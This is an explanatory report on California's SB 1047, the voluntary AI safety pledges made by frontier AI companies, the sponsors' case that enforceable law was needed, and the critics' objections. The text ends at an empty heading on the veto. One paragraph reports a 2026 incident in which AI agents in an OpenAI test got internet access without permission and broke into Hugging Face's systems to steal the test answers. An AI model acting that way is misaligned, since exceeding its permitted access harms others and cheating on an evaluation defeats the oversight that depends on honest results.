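# Why SB 1047's sponsors and safety advocates said voluntary AI safety commitments were not enough

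## The companies' pledges, the bill and its sponsors

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed legal safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

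By mid-2024, the frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had publicly promised to do much of what SB 1047 asked, including on testing, security and planning for severe risks. These promises were voluntary commitments, or pledges, which no court or agency could enforce as a legal duty. The bill's supporters argued that pledges were not enough and that the state should codify them, or turn them into law. How much of the bill was codification, and how much was new, depends on what the companies had promised.

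### What the companies had promised

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September. The signatories promised to have staff and outsiders test their models before release by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks. They promised to invest in protecting the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal insiders. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies also agreed to share information with one another and with governments about risks and attempts to get round safeguards. Other commitments covered labelling AI-generated content, reporting publicly on what models could and could not do, and researching harms to society.

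The White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. They set no standard for how much testing was enough and named nobody to check compliance. The companies also intended them to be temporary, lasting until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

The second set came on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including all seven of the first White House group and xAI, which had not signed in 2023. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable unless it could reduce them, and explain how the company would tell whether a model was approaching one. In the extreme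 case, where a company could not reduce the risks enough, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. Each company would set its own thresholds, though, and in mid-2024 most of the sixteen had promised a framework but not yet published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs.

### Wiener and the three co-sponsors

Wiener came to the subject through San Francisco's AI scene. In 2023 he attended a series of "A.I. salons" there, according to a New York Times account that the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes. That September he compared AI with social media, which he said society had let spread before weighing its risks.

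In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that helps shape the bill and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors, whose concerns differed.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit whose executive director is the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, spoke for it on the bill. The fund was the sponsor most directly concerned with catastrophic risk. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill and drew partly on anonymous sources among its supporters, guesses that the fund supplied some technical expertise that the effort badly needed. The guess is plausible, given how much of the bill's text concerns model testing.

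Encode Justice is a youth organisation led by its founder and president, Sneha Revanur. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, represented it in the last stages of the campaign. The group brought the campaign supporters and publicity. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who was glad to see the bill fail, credited it with recruiting more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill.

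The third co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, is a progressive group whose director, Teri Olle, talked more about corporate power than about catastrophe. The group was interested in CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would let academics and startups train models without a large company's money. Astral Codex Ten says that the group came up with the idea and that its wish list was merged with the safety advocates' into one bill. In 2023, Wiener's staff described CalCompute as building on an earlier Stanford proposal for a national research cloud.

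The companies' pledges were not prominent in the case for the bill at first. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, mentioned the voluntary commitments in one sentence, and the quoted statements from the three sponsors did not mention them. By late August the pledges had become central to the case for the bill. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, also from his office, Wiener said SB 1047 "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

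### From outline to veto

The bill began as SB 294, an "intent bill" that set out a framework for discussion and could not yet move through the legislature. Senator Scott Wiener's office outlined the framework in September 2023 in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Frontier developers would have to tell the state which risks they were testing for, what they would do at signs of danger, and when they would consider it dangerous to add new capabilities. The companies promised something close to this in Seoul eight months later. Unlike their promises, the outline included a reviewing body that could audit the plans, and it made developers liable if they failed to take precautions.

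Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a legislative history of the bill, lists ten rounds of amendment between March and August. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, the same day as the Seoul announcement. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on 29 August, and the bill went to the governor on 9 September.

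Published counts of the last two votes differ, though the bill passed by all of them. Wiener's office announced 49–15 in the Assembly and, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, 29–9 in the Senate. Later accounts repeated both figures. The official roll in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists 48 ayes and 16 noes. FastDemocracy gives 30–9 for the Senate, citing the page in the Senate's journal, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, gives the same count in its *Vote Record* (2024).

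Newsom vetoed the bill twenty days after receiving it. One of his objections was that it singled out models by size. Wiener's narrower successor bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

### What the August amendments removed

Descriptions of SB 1047 often mix up its versions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes a bill that would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities in the model. The developer would then certify that judgement under penalty of perjury and send it to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill also had the Division accredit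 auditors, review yearly certifications, advise the Attorney General on violations and charge fees to cover its costs.

The August amendments removed the Division and the perjury provision, leaving only civil penalties. The June version had required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, whereas the final version required reasonable care, meaning what a careful party would do in the circumstances, which a court can judge afterwards. The amendments also limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Finally, they provided that a company adapting someone else's model would take on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million doing so.

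The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that went to Newsom, kept part of the proposed regulator. It created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve rules written by an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, on audits and on the size of model that the law covered. But neither body would license models or approve a company's safety plan in advance.

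### What the final bill required

The duties applied to developers of covered models, which until 2027 meant mainly models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. When Wiener introduced the bill, his office said that such a model would be substantially more powerful than any that existed at the time.

The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm caused by information from a model if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information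 elsewhere.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model, build a way to shut it down and write a safety and security protocol setting out its plan for testing and safeguards. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model. Once a model was in use, the developer had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer and report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

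Only the Attorney General could sue to enforce these duties. The largest penalties were for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. Even if no harm had occurred, the Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply.

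### Pledge and duty compared

The table's second column combines the White House and Seoul commitments. No one could enforce them, so the last column covers only the bill.

| Subject | Had the companies promised it? | What the bill would have required | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Yes, in both sets | Assess the model for critical harm before release; keep records that let others repeat the tests | Attorney General |
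| Weight security | Yes, in 2023, for unreleased models | Reasonable protection from before training starts, including against sophisticated attackers | Attorney General |
| Published protocol | Yes, in Seoul, by February 2025 | Write a protocol before training, publish it with limited redactions, follow it as written | Attorney General, who could demand the full text |
| Shutdown capability | No; the nearest promise was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stayed above a threshold | Be able to halt training and every copy under the developer's control | Attorney General |
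| Outside audit | In part: outside red-teaming, but no audit of compliance | A yearly independent audit from 2026, with a redacted report made public | Attorney General, who could also sue auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No gagging of, or retaliation against, staff who go to the state; an anonymous internal channel | Attorney General; employees could seek a court order |
| Penalties | No | Civil penalties of up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, for harm or imminent threat; also damages | Attorney General, through the courts |

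Wiener's statement about codifying commitments fits the first three rows well, but not the last four, where the bill added measures the companies had never offered or had offered only in part. In June, the staff of the Assembly privacy committee made the narrower and more accurate claim that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement".

The Seoul pledge was stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because signatories promised not to develop a model at all if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. The bill's April version had a similar ban on starting training, but the final version restricted only use and release. The bill also had no counterpart to the companies' White House promise to share information with one another, since its incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General.

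Even where the pledges and the bill overlapped, each company would still have written its own protocol and chosen its own tests. But under the bill, a company with a weak protocol, or a good one that it ignored, would have had to defend that in court. In deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, the court could consider how good the protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of competitors building similar models.

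## Why the sponsors said pledges could not be relied on

Supporters of SB 1047 made their case against relying on pledges across letters, interviews and press statements. It comes down to five claims: no one could enforce the pledges, companies could change them, companies that kept them were at a competitive disadvantage, self-regulation had a poor record, and waiting for proof of harm meant acting too late. The claim about competition matters most, because it explains why a company might break a promise it had made sincerely.

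### No one could enforce them

Wiener argued that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments" for its health and safety. He wrote this in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which he sent on 11 August to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress who opposed the bill. After Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, Wiener's office released *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, in which he called the companies' commitments "admirable" but said such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

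One objection is that a promise can bind a company without a statute. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued this at a panel transcribed in Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). He said the commitments big technology companies make at the White House are "not really all that voluntary", because the companies know that officials can make trouble for them if they refuse. He added that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, had promised to pursue companies that lied about their AI. Wiener himself pointed to tort law as another constraint. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter of 1 July to two firms that invest in startups, he wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer.

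Each of these constraints leaves a gap. Political pressure works only while companies think a law may follow. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a false claim, but a company has not lied if it openly drops a pledge or if its pledge was too vague to break. Tort suits come after someone has been hurt. Thierer agreed that the country would need "more than self-regulation", but he thought existing agencies could supply the rest.

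### Companies could change them

In the July letter, Wiener wrote that voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". He did not name any company. The general point is hard to dispute, because a company can withdraw a pledge it has made.

But a company can revise its safety plan far more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute, which is useful when nobody is sure which tests are the right ones. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, told the Brookings audience that removing a mistake from a law takes another act of Congress. Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist on the panel who favoured regulation, admitted that "we don't currently know what guardrails we should put in place".

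Wiener told Lofgren that the bill addressed this by fixing the duty but leaving much of its content open. What counted as reasonable care would depend partly on industry practice and on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both of which could develop without a new vote. A company could replace a poor test with a better one, but it could not stop testing just because a rival had released something impressive. This answers Lieu's worry fairly well, though it would have left companies less certain what the law required of them.

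### Competition punished whoever kept them

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described safety as a "collective action problem", in which each party gains by cutting corners but all would be better off if none did. He was speaking to Luisa Rodriguez in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*, recorded while the bill was before the legislature. Calvin said companies can either invest in safety or make as much money and release products as quickly as possible, and "left to their own devices, companies are going to ...".

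Even a company with no rivals would face that conflict between profit and safety. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had made a stricter argument about competition on the Brookings panel in September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced the bill. He said developers know that the risk may be high and would all prefer not to cut corners, but each reasons that if it slows down, a less scrupulous company will get ahead.

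Hendrycks gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. OpenAI, which he thought was possibly the most responsible of the major developers, began as a nonprofit but took on a profit-making structure to raise capital. Employees who disliked its direction left to found Anthropic with a strong focus on safety, but he said competition then led Anthropic to behave "fairly similarly as well". He compared this competition to the way countries build up nuclear arsenals even though nobody wants them to be very large. He said the companies could not follow a more prudent course because they had no shared standards, no regulation and no "referee".

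Hendrycks's argument applies even if the companies meant what they promised, but Calvin was less charitable. He recalled that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had told Congress that he wanted to be regulated. Calvin thought companies that say this often mean that the government should require their rivals to do what they already do, and let them "self-certify" that they are doing it.

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended that the government license advanced models, an approach that Wiener described to Lofgren as more invasive than his own. OpenAI's leaders then opposed SB 1047, which fits Calvin's remark that regulation is easy to support in the abstract. Anthropic fits the remark less well. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory testing.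 Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. They may be right about the motive, but mandatory testing still goes further than self-certification.

SB 1047 also relied on the companies' own judgement. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defended the bill in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an opinion piece that Wiener's office helped to arrange. Bengio wrote that corporations must not "grade their own homework", yet he also praised the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks. The yearly outside audit would have only partly addressed this problem, since the auditor would have checked the company against a plan the company had written itself.

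### Two companies and a penalty

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem and what a law would have to do about it. Two companies, A and B, are about to release models, and each must decide whether to run its safety tests or skip them. The numbers show what each outcome is worth to A and then to B.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **A skips** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

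If company B tests, company A gets 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. If B skips, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. So A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both skip and get 4, although both would have gotten 6 by testing. A promise to test doesn't change these payoffs, and a company that keeps its promise while its rival skips gets 3, the worst result in the table.

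Now suppose a company that skips testing can expect to lose 3 in penalties. Skipping is then worth 5 or 1, while testing is still worth 6 or 3, so both companies test. Any expected penalty above 2 has this effect. Such a penalty also protects the careful company from being undercut, which is what Bengio meant when he wrote that legal commitments would "level the competitive playing field". Senator Wiener's office later argued for SB 53 in nearly the same words.

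The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the state collects a fine of 30 one time in a hundred, the expected loss is 0.3. Skipping is then worth 7.7 or 3.7, and both companies go back to skipping. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed 200 to deter them.

The fines in SB 1047 look more like the rare penalty of 30 than the certain penalty of 3. The largest fines would mostly have come after harm had occurred. The fine for a first violation was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so a company that had spent $100 million could have been fined at most $10 million. If that company saw a 1 in 100 chance that its model would cause harm and that a suit would then succeed, its expected fine would have been at most $100,000, or 0.1 percent of what it had spent. Damages could have been far larger, but they too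 would have come only after harm, and a company cannot pay more than it has.

The bill's supporters presented this leniency as a merit. Wiener assured the investors that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". Calvin said he liked liability because companies would not be liable if the risks never materialised. Both made the bill sound milder than its final text, which let the Attorney General act on an imminent threat and ask a court to order compliance before anyone was hurt. Those powers would probably have deterred developers more than the fines. Audits and whistleblower protections would have made it more likely that someone discovered a skipped test early, and a court could then have ordered the company to run it. The company would then have lost the head start it skipped the test to gain.

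### Reputation, customers and insurers

Reputation, like a statute, could give companies a reason to test. Amodei makes a case for reputation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling the process a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

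This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), liked the mechanism but worried that candidates might name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. Reputation also depends on what outsiders can see, and while they can read a published safety framework, they can rarely tell how hard a company looked for dangers in an unreleased model. Amodei does not think market forces are enough. The same essay proposes five principles for legislation, and in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that safety needs regulation "in addition to" liability.

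Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, according to a Reuters report cited in Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps, so the 14 days may grow. Still, Anthropic has chosen a much shorter delay on its own than it would accept if its rivals had to wait too, as Hendrycks's argument predicts.

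Customers have less reason to insist on tests for catastrophic risk than on tests for accuracy. A business suffers directly if the model it buys gives wrong answers, but most victims of an engineered virus would not be the developer's customers.

Insurance looks more promising and can make liability law work better, but only if that law exists and has some force. A premium turns a rare loss into a regular bill, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that skips its tests. But insurers charge only for losses their client would otherwise have to pay. In the example, cover for the one-in-a-hundred fine of 30 would cost about 0.3 plus the insurer's margin, which is too little to change anyone's decision. And if a disaster would cost more than the company owns, the company has little reason to insure against the excess.

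### The record of self-regulation

Wiener also appealed to experience, telling Lofgren that reliance on voluntary commitments "rarely serves society well, including in the technology sector". He had used social media as his example when he outlined the bill in 2023. The co-sponsors expressed a similar distrust after the veto, though the statements that Wiener's office published did not mention social media by name. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that most voters "don't trust companies to prioritize safety on their own". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice did not want young people to bear "the costs of what gets broken along the way", which sounds like an allusion to Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things".

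Wiener's complaint about social media was that society had acted too late, which is weak evidence about whether companies keep specific promises to test. Thierer also contrasted AI with the internet. He recalled at Brookings that people working on telecommunications policy in 1996 had barely mentioned the internet, whereas he could think of no technology that people had studied more thoroughly than AI before its widespread distribution.

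Hadfield had just told the same panel that AI was the first technology that academic laboratories could neither reproduce nor test. She and Thierer were talking about different things. Outsiders can have a great deal of public research on AI risk and still know almost nothing about the model a company plans to release next month, which is what the pledges were about.

Bengio compared AI to pharmaceuticals, aerospace and food safety, where society does not accept a company's assurances alone. Binding rules are normal for dangerous products, and SB 1047 was modest by comparison. Regulators must approve a new drug or airliner before it goes into use, but the bill required no such approval for AI models.

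### Waiting for proof

Calvin told Rodriguez that if legislators wait until a problem is "incredibly clear", "you're just going to be too late". He said the computing power used to train AI was growing faster than exponentially, while SB 1047 had already taken a year, would need more time to take effect, and might have to start again in another session. He also expected legislators to write a less careful law if they acted after a catastrophe. When Lofgren complained that the standards the bill referred to did not yet exist, Wiener replied that waiting for complete clarity would mean never legislating.

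Lieu argued for patience at Brookings. He wanted a commission of experts to advise Congress first, partly to allow time to see which predicted harms came about. He said that perhaps none would, or perhaps a few, together with "one really huge harm we haven't even thought of". A law written too early might therefore guard against the wrong harms.

In the interview with Calvin, Rodriguez also objected to his argument that the bill would cost companies little if the risks turned out to be unreal. She found this "kind of dismissive", since compliance costs money either way. Calvin replied that the costs were small compared with those of training a model, and that OpenAI and Anthropic already did similar work. He said that people insure their houses without being certain of a fire, and that a few percent chance of a very bad outcome justifies some spending. That is reasonable if compliance costs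 little, but he gave no figure. The analogy also supports precaution in general more than it supports this bill.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test gained access to the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the episode had vindicated the bill's supporters. The break-in happened before Congress had passed any comprehensive AI law, as Calvin would have expected. But it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it was also the kind of early warning that people who favour waiting hope for.

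### The 2026 call for a pact

After the Hugging Face break-in, Wiener asked the companies for a new voluntary agreement. On 3 September 2026 he signed *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) with New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, Illinois Representative Daniel Didech and a state senator from each of those two states. They called on all frontier AI companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, to slow the race for more capable models until safety work had overtaken it. The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The lawmakers did not propose a limit on the pace of development, choose a verifier or say what should happen to a company that left.

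They added that they did "not view this as a replacement for robust actions" by governments. They said they were turning to the companies because the technology was likely to move faster than government could.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), a local news report published the next day, included no reply from any company. The closest thing to a reply came on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. He said he had changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building better AI and the Hugging Face incident, and did not cite the lawmakers' letter as a reason.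 Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Endorsing a slower pace is easier than agreeing on one, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, so even a voluntary pact may need legal protection. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Amodei wanted the government to grant a waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow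 down. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

A verified pact would still have an important advantage over the earlier pledges, because each company could see whether the other had tested and respond in later rounds. The two-company example had only one round, but real companies release one model after another. Suppose that each company will stop testing for good if the other skips. A company that skips then gets 8 once and 4 in every later round, while if both keep testing, each gets 6 every round. Testing is the better choice if a company values each round at least half as much as the one before it. This works only if the companies can see whether the other has tested, which requires independent verification. It also fails if a company believes that the current round will decide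 the whole race.

Wiener's other complaints of 2024 would still apply even with verification, because no court could make a company stay in the pact and a new chief executive could withdraw from it. Dave Karpf raised a further doubt about Amodei's version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow.

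The letter is still consistent with Wiener's position on pledges. He had objected to making the public rely on them, and the letter asked for one as a stopgap while still pressing for laws. But Bores and colleagues also wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development "are likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe", which is harder to reconcile with the 2024 campaign. If they were right, laws like SB 1047, which set no limit on the pace of development, would not have been enough by themselves. In 2024 Calvin had argued that because government is slow, it should legislate early. By September 2026 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and state officials had concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not even meet the threshold for a report under SB 53.

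## The critics' objections and the replies

SB 1047's main critics objected to the requirements the bill would put in place of voluntary commitments, and seldom argued that the commitments were enough. In response to some of their objections, the legislature removed several of the provisions they attacked most before the bill reached Newsom.

### Criminal and civil liability

Y Combinator, which funds early-stage startups, warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This referred to the bill's perjury clause, which the August amendments removed. Wiener quoted the warning in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and called it a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not qualify.

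He was right about the law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) largely conceded the point in its reply of 2 August and made a better argument. Company officers would have had to swear to things nobody could state precisely, such as how much harm a model might cause. Their lawyers would have told them to list every conceivable danger, and the state would have learned very little from the resulting certificate. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, counted the clause among the bill's "arguably extraneous provisions".

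Wiener's assurance that the Attorney General could bring a civil suit only after a catastrophe was wrong even in July, because the bill then in print already covered imminent threats to public safety. Andreessen Horowitz did not mention that clause, but it did point out that the state could seek fines and an order to shut down or delete a model. The firm also exaggerated, writing as if the Attorney General, rather than a court, could impose these measures. Still, its account of when the state could act was closer to the bill's text than Wiener's.

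The firm also argued that existing law exposed developers to less liability than Wiener implied, because their contracts with users often bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. Yet the same letter called the bill unnecessary because federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Those bans punish the attacker, so if the company whose model helped the attacker is hard to sue, the bill would have filled a gap in the law.

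Wiener said startups had nothing to fear, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several startups in its portfolio had raised more than that, and that at least three models already exceeded one of the bill's thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The firm was counting operations used to train models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. The firm was right that training runs would soon reach that level. At the growth rate it cited, 4.1-fold a year, the largest runs would go from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months. But the bill covered a model trained from scratch only if it also cost more than $100 million to train, and the cost of a run of any given size falls as computing gets cheaper. The firm had a stronger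 case on fine-tuning, for which the bill set no minimum cost until the August amendments.

### Keeping a promise while opposing the duty

Wiener usually answered complaints about the bill's burden by saying that the large companies had already promised to do the testing. Even where that was true, a company could keep its promise and oppose a law requiring the testing without contradicting itself.

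Suppose a company spends two weeks checking whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus, finds nothing alarming and releases the model. Under a voluntary pledge, the company itself decides whether two weeks was enough, but under SB 1047 a court could decide after an attack that a careful developer would have taken six. The company would have to allow for that possibility and pay lawyers to prepare for it, even if it had done everything it promised. The bill's July text also gave the company little guidance. Andreessen Horowitz complained that it explained "reasonable assurance" only by saying that the term did not mean certainty.

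The final bill was less open to this objection. As Kohler and Klaus point out, tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, so a court could have asked the same question in a suit brought by a victim. SB 1047 added written duties and a public official who could enforce them without waiting for a victim. Companies that opposed this may have been sincere about their pledges, but their opposition shows how much a pledge leaves the company to decide, including whether it has kept its word.

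### Immature tests

Lofgren told Wiener that the standards in the bill "do not yet exist". About a week later, she and seven other California Democrats in the House made a similar argument to Newsom and urged him to veto the bill if it passed.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener pointed to the Seoul commitments and to a detailed draft on misuse risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in July. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi told the House Democrats that the bill would not have made the institute's guidance compulsory anyway. He added that many of the leading companies had already agreed to do the tests that the Democrats had implied were not yet possible.

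However, a draft is not an established standard, and agreeing to run tests does not ensure that the tests are good. Andreessen Horowitz objected that auditors would have no agreed benchmarks to audit against. The science of testing models was still immature well after the veto. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had no definitive way to tell whether a model could work independently for long periods and relied on substitute tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

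The critics were right about the tests, but that is a poor reason to wait. A year and a half later, the missing test still did not exist, and companies had kept releasing more capable models based on the tests they had. A duty of reasonable care could have relied on those tests too. The audits were harder to defend. Kohler and Klaus thought audits would help standards develop, which is plausible, but the first companies audited would have had to pay for audits while those standards were still being worked out.

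Lofgren also objected that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. Wiener answered that California considers bills one at a time and that about 30 others on AI were still moving through the legislature. He also denied that the bill was about far-fetched risks, and cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that AI models would soon be able to create new pathogens.

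### Companies leaving California

Lofgren saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. OpenAI quoted her approvingly when it came out against the bill on 21 August. Wiener replied that moving would gain a company nothing, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, the same way the state's privacy law works.

Andreessen Horowitz said the bill's text contained no such condition, so a court would presume that it applied only within California. The firm also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states. Lawyers often make alternative arguments, but these two are in tension, because the easier it was to escape the bill by moving, the less it would have burdened companies in other states. If the firm was right about the text, the legislature could have fixed the problem by adding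 a sentence.

The risk that companies would withhold products was more serious. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta had just held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Gandhi thought giving up the world's fifth-largest economy would not be a "sensible business calculation", but Apple and Meta had held products back from an even larger market. However, they withheld only particular products and did not leave the European Union. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI released a new frontier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, about a month later. SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047 did, so this is only weak evidence that the fears about SB 1047 were overblown.

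### Leaving it to Congress

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill mainly on the grounds that frontier models should be regulated "at the federal level". In its letter to Wiener, it described biological and nuclear risks as national security matters and said the federal government had the experts to handle them. It argued that if states competed for those experts, fewer would be available, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down.

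OpenAI said the federal government was acting, and cited the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, an executive order by President Biden and several bills that Congress had not passed. In effect, it was offering voluntary pledges as part of the alternative to a state law. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

Wiener replied the same day, saying that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. That was nearly right. In its letter, OpenAI objected to giving state bodies responsibility for weapons risks, but it did not dispute that companies should test their models or write safety protocols. Wiener said he too would prefer Congress to act but doubted it would. He had told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had not passed a major technology law "since computers used floppy disks".

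Gandhi had a better reply, because it works even if OpenAI was right about where the expertise lay. Congress can override a state law by passing its own, so California's law would have needed to last only until then. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not become law by early December. If California had followed OpenAI's advice in 2024, it would have waited more than two years with only pledges to rely on.

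### Anthropic's position

Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024 that it would support the bill if he amended it. It thought nobody yet knew enough to prescribe safety practices in advance, and proposed that the state focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. A court would then consider how good the company's safety plan had been. Before any harm occurred, the state would step in only if a company failed to publish or carry out a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent danger of catastrophe.

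Wiener adopted much of this in August. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

Liability after harm would have deterred companies only weakly, for the same reasons that SB 1047's fines would have. By 2026, Amodei was asking for mandatory testing as well.

### The veto

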